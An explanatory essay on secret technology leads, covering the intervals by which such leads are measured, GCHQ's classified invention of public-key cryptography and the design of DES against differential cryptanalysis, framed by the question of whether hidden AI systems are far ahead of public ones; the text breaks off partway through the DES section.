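# Secret technology leads in cryptography and defense, and what they suggest about hidden AI capabilities

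## What a secret lead is and how to measure one

An organization holds a secret lead when it has made a discovery or built a working device that outside researchers have not yet made themselves and do not know it has. Governments have held such leads in codebreaking, cipher design and aircraft. The most cited cases are public-key cryptography at the British agency GCHQ, the attack that shaped the American cipher DES, and stealth aircraft. The secret holder is the agency, contractor or company that has the finding and does not publish it. The open field consists of the researchers who do publish, together with all publicly available knowledge.

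Some people infer that because agencies have hidden discoveries for years at a time, the best AI systems may be years ahead of anything the public has seen. In one version of this argument, a government has the hidden system. The person who asked *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs?* on the forum LessWrong had met people outside the AI field who thought it likely that the US government had secret models more powerful than those of the AI companies. One person replied that the chance that any government had independently built something close to the companies' models was "very small".

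In the other version, the hidden system is an unreleased company model, one that the developer has trained and may use internally but has not offered to the public. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, claims that systems "considerably ahead of what the public can access" increasingly stay inside corporate labs. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay, argues instead that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, although it considers a secret burst of progress plausible. The commentary's example is an OpenAI model with gold-medal skill at competition mathematics, which the company would hold back for months, not years.

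The phrase "years ahead" can mislead in the older cases too. In 2004, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Legacy of DES* that because academics had needed two decades to see that certain changes to DES made it stronger, the US agency behind the changes had been two decades ahead of the state of the art in the 1970s. The agency's overall lead may have been that large, but the time outsiders needed to explain one design does not establish it.

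### Ciphers, agencies and classification

Much of the evidence comes from cryptography, so some of its terms need defining first. A cipher is a method for turning a readable message, called the plaintext, into text that only the intended recipient can turn back. The key is the secret information that determines how the method runs in a given use. For example, a toy cipher shifts every letter forward in the alphabet by the same number of places, and that number is the key. With a key of 3, the plaintext HELLO becomes KHOOR. The two correspondents can make the method public and keep only the number secret, but this cipher is still useless because only 25 keys change the message and an eavesdropper can try them all.

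Modern ciphers use keys made of bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all, and a 40-bit key has about a trillion. Schneier explains that a cipher's strength depends on its mathematics as well as its key length. A flaw in the mathematics may offer a shortcut to the key, and such a shortcut is a typical secret for a codebreaking agency. It may fill only a few pages, and outsiders have no equipment to photograph.

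GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, is Britain's signals intelligence agency, which means it intercepts and reads other people's communications. It replaced the Government Code and Cypher School, which dated from 1919, in 1946, according to The National Archives' *Records created or inherited by Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ)*. Its arm for protecting Britain's own communications was CESG (originally the Communications-Electronics Security Group), which is now part of the National Cyber Security Centre. In the Government Security Profession's *GCHQ the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance* (2014), an official who joined CESG in the late 1980s wrote that its job then was to provide the equipment that protected the government's most sensitive secrets. Parliament did not write both missions into law until 1994, about seventy-five years after the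 work began.

The American counterpart is the National Security Agency (NSA), which has the same two missions, foreign signals intelligence and protection. NSA's *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024) describes the agency's research group as the largest in-house one in US intelligence, and NSA's *Research Overview* lists designing strong cryptography among the group's tasks. A mathematician who finds a new way to attack ciphers also learns how to build one that resists the attack, so an agency with both missions risks revealing the attack if it publishes the defense.

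Classification is the legal means of keeping such findings secret. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the American rules. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official must also name a date or event at which the classification ends. The default is ten years, which the official can extend to twenty-five.

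Records of permanent historical value normally become open after twenty-five years, but an agency head may withhold information whose release would impair US cryptologic systems or activities, in most cases for up to fifty years from the date of the record and sometimes for longer. Information can also stay officially secret after it leaks, because an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify it, and an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record whose existence is classified. A researcher who suspects that an agency reached her result first may therefore have no way to find out. In Britain, GCHQ's files at The National Archives stay closed for thirty years unless the catalogue states otherwise.

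### Four intervals

The rediscovery gap is the time from a secret discovery until researchers working in the open make the same discovery. The concealment period runs from the secret discovery until the public learns that the secret holder had it. The rival gap runs from when the secret holder has a working capability until an adversary or competitor has the same capability. The use lag is the time from a discovery to its first working use by whoever made it.

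An invented case shows how far apart these can be. In 1980 a mathematician at an agency finds a shortcut that breaks a common type of cipher. The method needs a special machine, which the agency first uses to read a message in 1983. In 1984 a university researcher who has never heard of the agency's work publishes the same shortcut. A foreign intelligence service reads her paper and has its own machine running by 1989. The agency keeps its work secret until 2015, when it releases an internal history and the retired mathematician gives an interview.

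| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use lag | Agency's discovery, 1980 | Agency's first working use, 1983 | 3 years |
| Rediscovery gap | Agency's discovery, 1980 | University paper, 1984 | 4 years |
| Rival gap | Agency's first working use, 1983 | Foreign service's working machine, 1989 | 6 years |
| Concealment period | Agency's discovery, 1980 | Release of the history, 2015 | 35 years |

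The agency found a shortcut for breaking the cipher in 1980, and the open field had it by 1984. For the first three of those four years the agency had no machine to run it on, so it spent only one year reading messages by a method that nobody outside knew. From 1984 onward, the only remaining secret was that the agency had found the method first. When the public learned this in 2015, a newspaper could have reported accurately that the agency had broken the cipher thirty-five years before the public heard of it, but most readers would have wrongly taken this to mean that the agency had been thirty-five years ahead.

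The concealment period can also be the shorter of the two intervals. When an air force unveils a new aircraft, the concealment ends, but engineers elsewhere may need another ten years to work out how to build one.

The claim that hidden AI systems are years ahead of public ones concerns the rediscovery gap, or the rival gap if the comparison is between one developer and another. A long concealment period alone does not support that claim. Stories about secret science still tend to report the concealment period, because it is the longest number and the one that a dramatic announcement reveals.

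The difference between intervals also helps reconcile short estimates of how long secrets last with secrets that lasted for decades. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. The Pentagon asked it how long classified information could be expected to stay unknown to potential enemies. The task force estimated perhaps five years on average for tightly controlled information, and said no one should rely on more than one year for vital information. These estimates concern enemies, who may learn a thing long before the public does. The task force thought that classification might sometimes work better against America's friends than against its adversaries, in which case researchers in the open field could be the last to know. The figures are also the judgment of experienced people, who themselves used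 the word "guess", and the report gives no tally of cases to support them.

Use lags also occur on the open side. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, described a partly censored 1989 NSA paper that staged a debate over whether to share cryptologic technology with other countries. Both sides acknowledged how fast public expertise was growing. The side against sharing based its case on the wide gap outside the agency between what theory allowed and what people had deployed, rather than on the agency's better mathematics, an advantage it seemed to think was shrinking. An agency in that position can go on reading messages for years after the rediscovery gap has closed, because its targets have not acted on what is in the journals.

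Real cases are harder to date than an invented one. The start date nearly always comes from the secret holder, who controls the documents and may have a stake in the date. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US Department of Defense profile of one of the open discoverers of public-key cryptography, describes GCHQ's priority as something GCHQ claimed. The end date depends on what counts as the same discovery. One group may have only the idea, another a proof that it can work, and a third a device in daily use. Comparing the first group's idea with the third group's device overstates the gap. Some gaps have no end date because the open field has not yet caught up, so nobody outside can measure them.

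It is also hard to judge an agency's lead in a whole field from one discovery. The agency may be ten years ahead on one method and level with everyone else, or behind them, on the rest. The Defense Science Board warned that any lead gained through secrecy would be "transitory unless each advance is followed by another". To keep its lead, an agency must therefore make each new discovery before outsiders reach the previous one. A single famous case cannot show that this happened.

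### How a lead ends

Secret leads end in five ways: independent rediscovery, exposure through use or accident, a leak, espionage, and deliberate release. A lead's length can be measured in more than one way, and an event that ends the lead by one measure does not always end it by another.

Independent rediscovery closes the rediscovery gap but may change nothing else. The outsider publishes without knowing that the agency got there first, and the agency can stay silent, as in the invented case. Rivals can rediscover things too. The Defense Science Board observed that Britain and China did not take long to develop hydrogen weapons, despite costly American and Soviet efforts at technical secrecy. It reasoned that a reasonably sophisticated group can work out some kinds of technical information for itself once it decides the effort is worthwhile.

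Exposure happens because using a secret capability reveals something about it. An enemy whose plans keep failing may begin to suspect that someone is reading his messages. An aircraft may crash where strangers can collect the pieces, or an army may capture equipment in battle. Even without a mishap, many more people know how a system works once it is in service, which is why the task force proposed relaxing classification after deployment. Exposure usually reveals that something can be done before it reveals the method, and it may never reveal the method. Just knowing that it can be done may be very useful to a competitor who was unsure whether to try. The task force even said that nobody had ever managed to keep the truly important discoveries secret, and its leading example was the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work.

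In a leak, an insider tells the public without permission. If the leaked papers reveal only that a program exists, the concealment period ends but the rediscovery gap continues. If they contain the method, nobody can know how long the open field would have taken to find it independently. Leaks also vary in reliability. The task force complained of frequent disclosures by officials, news media and "quasi-technical journals", and in the same passage doubted that much of the material was reliable.

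Espionage ends the rival gap but often leaves other gaps open, because the thief has as much reason as the victim to keep quiet. The Soviet Union learned of America's wartime nuclear weapons work very quickly, despite its strict classification. After such a theft, the secret holder may believe it still has a lead over its rival, and the public may not know about the discovery or the theft.

Deliberate release is the only way for a secret lead to end on a date the holder chooses. The time limit on a file may run out, or officials may decide that they have more to gain from publishing than from keeping the secret. In exceptional cases, the White House order lets an official declassify information that still qualifies for protection if the public interest in it outweighs the likely damage. A release that includes the method affects measurement in the same way as a full leak, because it ends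 the rediscovery gap early.

Researchers can study only the secrets that have come out, because a secret that has held leaves no disclosure date to record. A commenter on *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a forum review of the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's 1989 essay against technological secrecy, made the same point, that nobody can fully observe the relevant evidence or sample it fairly. The US government does occasionally publish a count of what it keeps secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an American inventor to keep the contents of a patent application secret. The US Congress reported 3,435 such orders in midsummer 1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. Those totals do not show how many of the inventions were ahead of public research, or by how long.

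## Public-key cryptography at GCHQ before Diffie and Hellman

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, and someone had to deliver it safely. Public-key cryptography removes the need for that delivery. Each user makes a pair of related keys, gives out one for other people to encrypt with, and keeps the other, which is the only one that decrypts. Online banking and shopping depend on it. Three GCHQ employees worked out the idea and its main methods between 1970 and 1976, and American academics independently published the same idea and methods in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work publicly until December 1997.

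### The problem of delivering keys

The letter-shift cipher with a key of 3 works only if both correspondents know the 3. Stronger ciphers of the time also required a shared key, and sharing keys becomes harder as a network grows. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who were at Stanford University, pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that *n* users form (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, each of which may want its own key. A thousand users form 499,500 pairs. Diffie and Hellman had in mind companies that had never dealt with each other and could not wait for a courier to deliver a key.

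The British armed forces faced the problem earlier. According to the science writer Simon Singh in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), senior officers in the late 1960s foresaw cheap, small radios for every soldier and realized that they could never deliver keys to that many soldiers. At the beginning of 1969 they asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at CESG, to look into the problem.

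Ellis wrote in his 1987 memoir, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, that he had at first seen no point in looking for a way around shared keys. He did not see how a recipient could read a message that an interceptor couldn't unless the recipient knew something the interceptor didn't. A Bell Telephone Laboratories report of October 1944, on a wartime study called Project C43, changed his mind. Its author, whose name Ellis never learned, proposed that the recipient of a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear speech buried in noise, but the recipient could subtract the noise because he had made it and knew exactly what it was.

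The speaker needs no key. The eavesdropper can know all about the system, and even own an identical terminal, without being able to read the message. If he tries to pose as the recipient by adding his own noise, he only ruins the message for the real recipient. Practical drawbacks kept the scheme out of use, but it was a counterexample to something that everyone, including Ellis, had thought obvious. Unlike in ordinary encryption, the recipient took part in encrypting the message.

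### Ellis's existence proof

Ellis then wondered, in bed one night, whether ordinary enciphered text could have the same property, and he proved in a few minutes that it could. He set out the proof in January 1970 in a secret CESG report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. By "non-secret" he meant that the interceptor could know the method and see every transmission.

Ellis gave an existence proof, which shows that something is possible without showing how to build it. He began from the fact that any cipher machine is equivalent to a table listing the output for each possible input. He could therefore design tables before working out how to build the machine. He used three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and allowed the interceptor to have copies of them all.

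1. The recipient picks a random number *k* and keeps it to himself. He looks it up in M1, which is a simple list, and sends the sender the number he finds there, *x*.
2. The sender looks up *x* together with his message *p* in M2, a square table, and sends back the entry, *z*.
3. The recipient looks up *z* together with *k* in M3, another square table, and finds *p*.

A small example using the numbers 1 to 4 shows how the tables work together. The recipient picks *k* = 3, which M1 turns into 4, and sends *x* = 4. In M2, the column for *x* = 4 turns the messages 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 1, 4 and 2. The sender wants to send the message 2, so he replies with *z* = 1. The recipient then looks up 1 in M3's column for *k* = 3, which reverses that column of M2, and recovers the message 2.

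The interceptor has seen 4 and 1. He can search M1 for the 4, or the right column of M2 for the 1. With four entries, this takes seconds. Ellis put the entries in random order, so no method is quicker than searching. He also assumed numbers of about 100 bits, which means about 10³⁰ entries to search.

Ellis himself pointed out that he had assumed an interceptor could not make 2¹⁰⁰ trials, yet for numbers that long the correspondents' M2 table would need 2²⁰⁰ entries. He answered that nobody was supposed to build the table. The tables showed that his requirements were consistent, and a compact formula might exist that behaved in the same way. Existing equipment could already imitate M1 and M2. M3 was harder because it had to undo M2 for someone who knew *k* and for nobody else. Ellis had looked for such a process and failed, though he wrote that his attempts had at times seemed "tantalisingly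 near to success".

According to Richard Walton, a colleague whom Singh interviewed, GCHQ's experts checked the proof and accepted it. But for more than three years, nobody at GCHQ could think of a way to put it into practice.

### Cocks's scheme and RSA

Clifford Cocks, who had trained in number theory, joined GCHQ in September 1973. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that he worked out how to implement it in no more than half an hour. He later thought it had helped that he knew little about cryptography and did not know how many people had already failed.

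Cocks's write-up, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), is dated 20 November and is very short. The method uses remainders, where "*a* mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing *a* by *N*. The recipient picks two large secret prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, such that *P* does not divide *Q* − 1 and *Q* does not divide *P* − 1, and sends out their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number *C* smaller than *N* and sends *D* = *C*ᴺ mod *N*.

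To decrypt, the recipient finds a number *P*′ for which *P* × *P*′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *Q* − 1, and a number *Q*′ for which *Q* × *Q*′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *P* − 1. Raising *D* to the power *P*′ gives the message's remainder mod *Q*, and raising it to the power *Q*′ gives the remainder mod *P*. Only one number below *N* has both remainders, so together they identify the message.

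Take *P* = 5 and *Q* = 7, so that *N* = 35, and let the message be 2.

- The sender computes 2³⁵, which is 34,359,738,368. Dividing by 35 leaves 18, and he sends 18.
- The recipient finds *P*′ = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves 1 on division by 6, and *Q*′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1 on division by 4.
- He computes 18⁵, which leaves 2 on division by 7, and 18³, which leaves 2 on division by 5.
- The only number below 35 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2.

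The method works because, by Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power *Q*, where *Q* is prime, does not change its remainder mod *Q*. So when the sender raises the message to the power *P* × *Q*, the effect mod *Q* is the same as raising it to the power *P*, and the recipient undoes this by raising the result to the power *P*′. The same reasoning holds with *P* and *Q* swapped.

An interceptor who wants to decrypt in this way needs *P* and *Q* but has only their product, *N*. A small number such as 35 is easy to factor, but the work grows quickly with larger numbers. Cocks estimated that the sender's and recipient's work would grow roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in *N*, while the interceptor's work to factor *N* would grow roughly as the fourth root of *N* itself. For a 100-digit *N*, that is about 10²⁵ steps. He also noted that the recipient could safely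 use one *N* for many messages. Seeing some of the plaintext would not help an enemy, who could already make as many matching pairs of plaintext and ciphertext as he liked.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) issued their own version, now known by their initials as RSA, on 4 April 1977. The recipient again publishes the product *N* of two primes *P* and *Q*, but also chooses numbers *e* and *d* whose product leaves 1 on division by (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1). He publishes *e* and keeps *d* secret. The sender raises the message to the power *e*, and the recipient raises the result to the power *d*, each keeping only the remainder on division by *N*. Cocks's scheme is the special case in which *e* equals *N*. In the example, (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1) is 24 and *e* is 35, so *d* can be 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 leaves 1 on division by 24. Raising 18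 to the 11th power and dividing by 35 leaves 2, the original message.

RSA lets the recipient choose *e*, and a small *e* spares the sender most of the arithmetic. Ellis considered the differences superficial and called the two algorithms variants of one method, which is correct as far as encryption goes.

### Williamson's two schemes

Cocks explained his scheme at the start of 1974 to Malcolm Williamson, a friend since school who had also just joined GCHQ. Williamson did not believe it, so he took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake. He found none, but he devised a new method in the process.

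*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) described a scheme in which the message is sent three times and the two parties never have to share a key. It works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back, the sender removes the first padlock and posts the box again, and the recipient unlocks it. Ellis had already thought of this arrangement, which needs two encryptions that can be removed in either order. Williamson encrypted by raising numbers to powers, because the result is the same whichever power is applied first.

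Ellis later restated the scheme in ordinary arithmetic. In a small example, both sides work with remainders mod 23, and the message is 2. The sender's secret power is 3, and a power of 15 undoes it. The recipient's is 5, and a power of 9 undoes it. The sender transmits 2³ = 8. The recipient raises 8 to the 5th power and returns the remainder, 16. The sender raises 16 to the 15th power and transmits the remainder, 9. The recipient raises 9 to the 9th power and gets the remainder 2, which is the message. An interceptor sees 8, 16 and 9, but Williamson knew of no practical way to recover the message from such numbers if the prime was large enough. He acknowledged that the scheme was wasteful, because it sent three bits for every bit of message, compared with two for Cocks's.

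Williamson's other scheme is much neater and produces a shared key instead of carrying a message. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), dated 10 August, describes it. Everyone knows a base *x* and a modulus *q*. One person picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ mod *q*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends *x*ᵇ mod *q*. Each raises the number received to their own secret power, and both get *x*ᵃᵇ mod *q*. With *x* = 5, *q* = 23, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, they send 4 and 10. One computes 10⁴ mod 23, the other computes 4³ mod 23, and both get 18. An eavesdropper could compute the key by finding *a* from *x*ᵃ mod *q*, which is called taking a discrete logarithm, but nobody knew a fast way to do that for well-chosen large numbers.

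Diffie and Hellman published this same key exchange in November 1976, and it is named after them. The only difference Ellis identified was that they required *q* to be prime.

It is not certain when Williamson thought of the key exchange. Ellis wrote that Williamson put it on paper "much later than he thought of it". Singh, who interviewed Williamson, places the discovery in that five-hour session in early 1974, but Williamson's January 1974 note contains only the three-pass scheme. He opened his August 1976 note by describing it as a much-delayed reply to some calculations of cost and speed. He explained that he had delayed partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, since he had no proof that his method was secure. None of the released papers from before that August describes the key exchange.

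### How far ahead GCHQ was

According to the dated documents, the time between GCHQ's discovery and public rediscovery was different for each of the three discoveries. GCHQ disclosed all three in December 1997, so the periods of secrecy differ only in when they began.

| Discovery | GCHQ document | Open publication | Rediscovery gap | Concealment period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encrypting without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | Nearly 28 years |
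| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4½ months | 24 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months | 21 years |

GCHQ's lead on the key exchange may have been even shorter than three months. The journal received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript on 3 June 1976, almost ten weeks before Williamson dated his note, though they may have added the method after submitting it. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for NSA's history center, dates their discovery to August, the month of Williamson's note. Judging by the documents alone, the two sides found the method at nearly the same time. If Williamson already had it in January 1974, GCHQ led by almost three years.

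The June 1976 date for the basic idea comes from a conference paper, but Diffie and Hellman had already presented parts of their work at a workshop in June 1975. By the usual account, Ralph Merkle took up the problem in 1974 as a student at Berkeley, independently of both groups. In *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, he showed that two people can agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

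In Merkle's method, one person sends the other, for example, a million puzzles. Each takes about a million steps to solve and contains a key and a serial number. The other person solves one puzzle at random and announces its serial number, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle had that number and has to solve about half of them on average, which takes about 500 billion steps. That is a modest margin of safety, and Diffie and Hellman called the method a partial solution. It was not published until 1978, but if Ellis's lead is measured to when an outsider had the idea rather than to when a journal printed it, he was less than five years ahead.

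Public researchers also moved faster once they had the idea. They took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's June 1976 paper to RSA, while GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme. Ellis read the June paper and, in a classified report that July, judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make the scheme work, but according to Bomgardner they had worked it out a month later.

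### What GCHQ missed, and why it built nothing

Diffie and Hellman saw a second use for the idea, the digital signature. A signature on paper is useful because anyone can check it and only one person can produce it. Diffie and Hellman showed that any public-key cryptosystem can provide a digital equivalent. With RSA, a person signs a message by applying her private number *d* to it, and anyone can check the result by applying her public number *e*. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman put signatures in the title of their paper. Signatures do not appear in the released British notes. As late as 1987, Ellis praised the symmetry between *e* and *d* because it simplified the equipment.

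In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) concluded that GCHQ had found the mathematics but never understood its significance. He argued that because armies send keys down a chain of command and soldiers don't need to write to strangers, the British saw neither signatures nor a solution to key management. He seems to be right about signatures but is wrong about key management. In his 1970 report, Ellis called setting keys remotely a "very profitable use" for such a system, although he thought his own model was unsuited to it, and Williamson intended his exchange to produce a key for an ordinary cipher.

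GCHQ also missed schemes based on the knapsack problem, which is to work out which weights in a list add up to a given total. Merkle and Hellman presented one such cipher in 1977. Ellis admitted that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it, but added that such schemes had turned out to be weak. Schneier mentions that GCHQ missed the ElGamal algorithm too, a later academic method.

In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalled that his superiors at GCHQ thought very seriously about using his scheme but decided that it cost too much, which he considered correct at the time. The scheme was meant to save money on delivering keys, but it would have needed special-purpose hardware and would still have been very slow. Williamson's 1976 figures suggest the same difficulty. He guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce one shared key of 1,600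 bits. He believed that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph and that existing technology was good enough, but he wanted more work on the theory first.

In his 1999 article *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, the journalist Duncan Campbell blamed secrecy for the lack of progress. He argued that an academic with Williamson's doubts could have consulted the best people anywhere, while Williamson had nobody to reassure him. This argument is only partly convincing. Williamson worked in the same organization as Cocks, and when he wished for someone who knew more number theory, he wanted help choosing suitable values for his method. The academics had no proof of security either, but they published anyway, which allowed other people to try to break what they had proposed.

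GCHQ therefore still hadn't put its discovery to use by the end of the 1970s, and without a working capability it had no lead over rivals to measure. Schneier wrote that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the American STU-III secure telephone, appeared only in the mid-1980s. Campbell reported that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties first learned of the idea from *Scientific American*. By 1986 the RSA algorithm was running in American monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

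### How the story came out

The secret had spread beyond GCHQ long before 1997. Cocks said that GCHQ shared his idea with its intelligence allies. The NSA knew of it by 1976, earlier than the early 1980s date that Singh gives. On 15 October 1976, Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, wrote a memorandum on Diffie and Hellman's work with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". He traced the use of discrete logarithms to a Top Secret paper that Williamson had written in 1974.

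Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers refused. GCHQ had never sought its own patent, partly because doing so would have revealed the method.

Diffie heard a rumor about the British work and in September 1982 went to Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters, to ask Ellis about it. The two accounts of that evening differ. In Ellis's classified memorandum, which Bomgardner quotes, Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" In Singh's version, Ellis hesitated, then told Diffie that "you people did much more with it than we did". Ellis wrote the memorandum for his employers, so he had good reason to leave out such a remark.

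GCHQ's managers nearly published the work in 1984. By then the mathematics had been public for years, and they wanted to win the confidence of customers outside the military and the diplomatic service. Walton told Singh that they dropped the plan because of the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired British intelligence officer. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, GCHQ also stayed silent for so long because it did not want to reveal how closely it worked with the NSA.

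In 1997 Cocks was due to speak at a conference in Cirencester about new, unclassified work on RSA. If someone in the audience had asked whether he had invented RSA, GCHQ's policy would have required him to deny it, so GCHQ decided to let him describe its earlier work. CESG put Ellis's 1987 memoir on its website, and on 16 December Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, told a mailing list of cryptographers that it was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. Cocks gave his talk on 18 December, but Ellis had died on 25 November.

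Ellis's discovery has been public since the 1997 disclosure, after which CESG published a series of papers going back to 1970. In March 2016 GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, released facsimiles of two reports that Ellis wrote in 1970, the January paper and a companion from May on analog signals. In his accompanying speech at MIT, *Front doors and strong locks* (2016), he remarked that 46 years seemed a long enough wait, and The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) described the papers as having been classified for almost fifty years. Counting to 2016 would overstate how long the discovery was secret by eighteen years.

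### Doubts about the British account, and the NSA's claim to be first

GCHQ's claim to have invented public-key cryptography first initially rested on texts it had put online itself. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". CESG had converted the papers into web pages, did not say where they had first appeared or who had received them, and would not provide copies of the originals. Historians therefore could not rule out that someone had altered the wording or dates.

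The online versions contain errors. In Williamson's 1976 note, one key exchange takes about 13 million basic steps at 25 milliseconds each, for a total of about five minutes. At that speed it would take almost four days. The total is right only if each step takes 25 microseconds, so either Williamson or whoever retyped his note got the unit wrong. Such an error suggests careless copying more than forgery.

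Better evidence has come out since. The 2016 facsimile shows Ellis's report with its Secret markings and three tables, and the files that Baker passed on to other cryptographers in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* (2016) carry CESG report numbers 3006 and 3007. Arenth's memorandum is stronger evidence for Williamson, because an official of another agency wrote it in 1976, when GCHQ had no public reputation in the matter to protect. It confirms that Williamson had a method based on discrete logarithms in 1974, but that method could be either his three-pass scheme of January 1974 or the key exchange. Cocks's date has less outside support. Williamson's January 1974 note cites Cocks's paper, and Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) relays a report that a secret NSA review of 1986 cited all three men. Diffie, who had more to lose than anyone,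 said in Campbell's article that he accepted the British claim of a parallel invention.

The NSA's own claim is much weaker. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the agency, said in a speech that it had discovered public-key methods first. Campbell reports that Inman dated the discovery to the early 1970s. CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a report of a lecture by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, reports that Inman dated it to a decade before Diffie and Hellman. Inman offered no evidence for either date.

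At a colloquium in 1993, Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA official, traced the invention of public-key cryptography to National Security Action Memorandum 160, which President Kennedy signed in June 1962. The memo concerned locks to prevent unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons in Europe. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, among others, takes it as evidence that the NSA invented public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman. The declassified text doesn't mention public-key cryptography, and an ordinary cipher is enough to arm a weapon by remote control. Bellovin has suggested that the government also wanted proof of who had given the order, which digital signatures can provide, but he was guessing at the contents of passages that are still classified.

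Campbell thought that Inman might have been incompletely briefed and had claimed British work for his own agency. Arenth's memorandum fits that explanation. When the NSA assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work in 1976, he traced the method to Williamson in Cheltenham. Bomgardner's account, written decades later for the NSA's own history center, also credits the secret discovery to three Britons and no Americans. An earlier NSA paper may still be in a classified file, but nobody has produced one.

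## Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) published their cipher in full but kept the reasons for its design secret, whereas GCHQ had kept an entire method secret and built nothing with it. IBM developed DES around 1974 with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977 to protect its unclassified data, and banks came to rely on it. The IBM team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that compares how a cipher treats two slightly different messages. They built DES to resist this attack without disclosing it, and academics did not publish it until 1990.

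Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, recalled in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the work began in the early 1970s, when a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the traffic between the customer's cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorized a payment, and replay it until the machine was empty.

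The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a government agency, wanted a standard cipher at about the same time. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the agency's successor, explains that military ciphers were secret and that few people in business or universities knew much about encryption. The NBS therefore asked the NSA to help it judge the candidates. The NBS intended to publish the winning cipher, so its security had to depend on the key alone.

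### How DES encrypts a block

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves of 32 and then repeats one procedure sixteen times. Each repetition is called a round and has four steps:

1. The cipher copies one half into eight groups of six bits. Neighboring groups share two bits, which is how 32 bits fill 48 places.
2. It combines each group with six bits of the key by XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.
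3. Each group goes into its own S-box, a fixed table that replaces six bits with four.
4. The cipher shuffles the resulting 32 bits in a fixed order and XORs them into the other half.

The two halves then swap roles for the next round. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, and every other step could be written as a set of simple XOR equations. Coppersmith noted that if the S-boxes were linear too, the entire cipher would be linear and trivial to break, so the security of DES depends heavily on the numbers in those eight tables.

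### Why the key cancels

In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts two messages under the same key and follows only the difference between them through DES. He would soon lose track of a single message, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box in every round.

Suppose the six bits headed for the first S-box are 101110 in one message and 011010 in the other. Their XOR is 110100, where each 1 marks a position where the messages differ. If the six key bits are 101010, XORing them with each message's bits gives the S-box inputs 000100 and 110000, whose XOR is again 110100. The difference is the same for any key, because the key flips the same positions in both messages: (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The attacker therefore knows the difference going into the S-box without knowing anything about the key.

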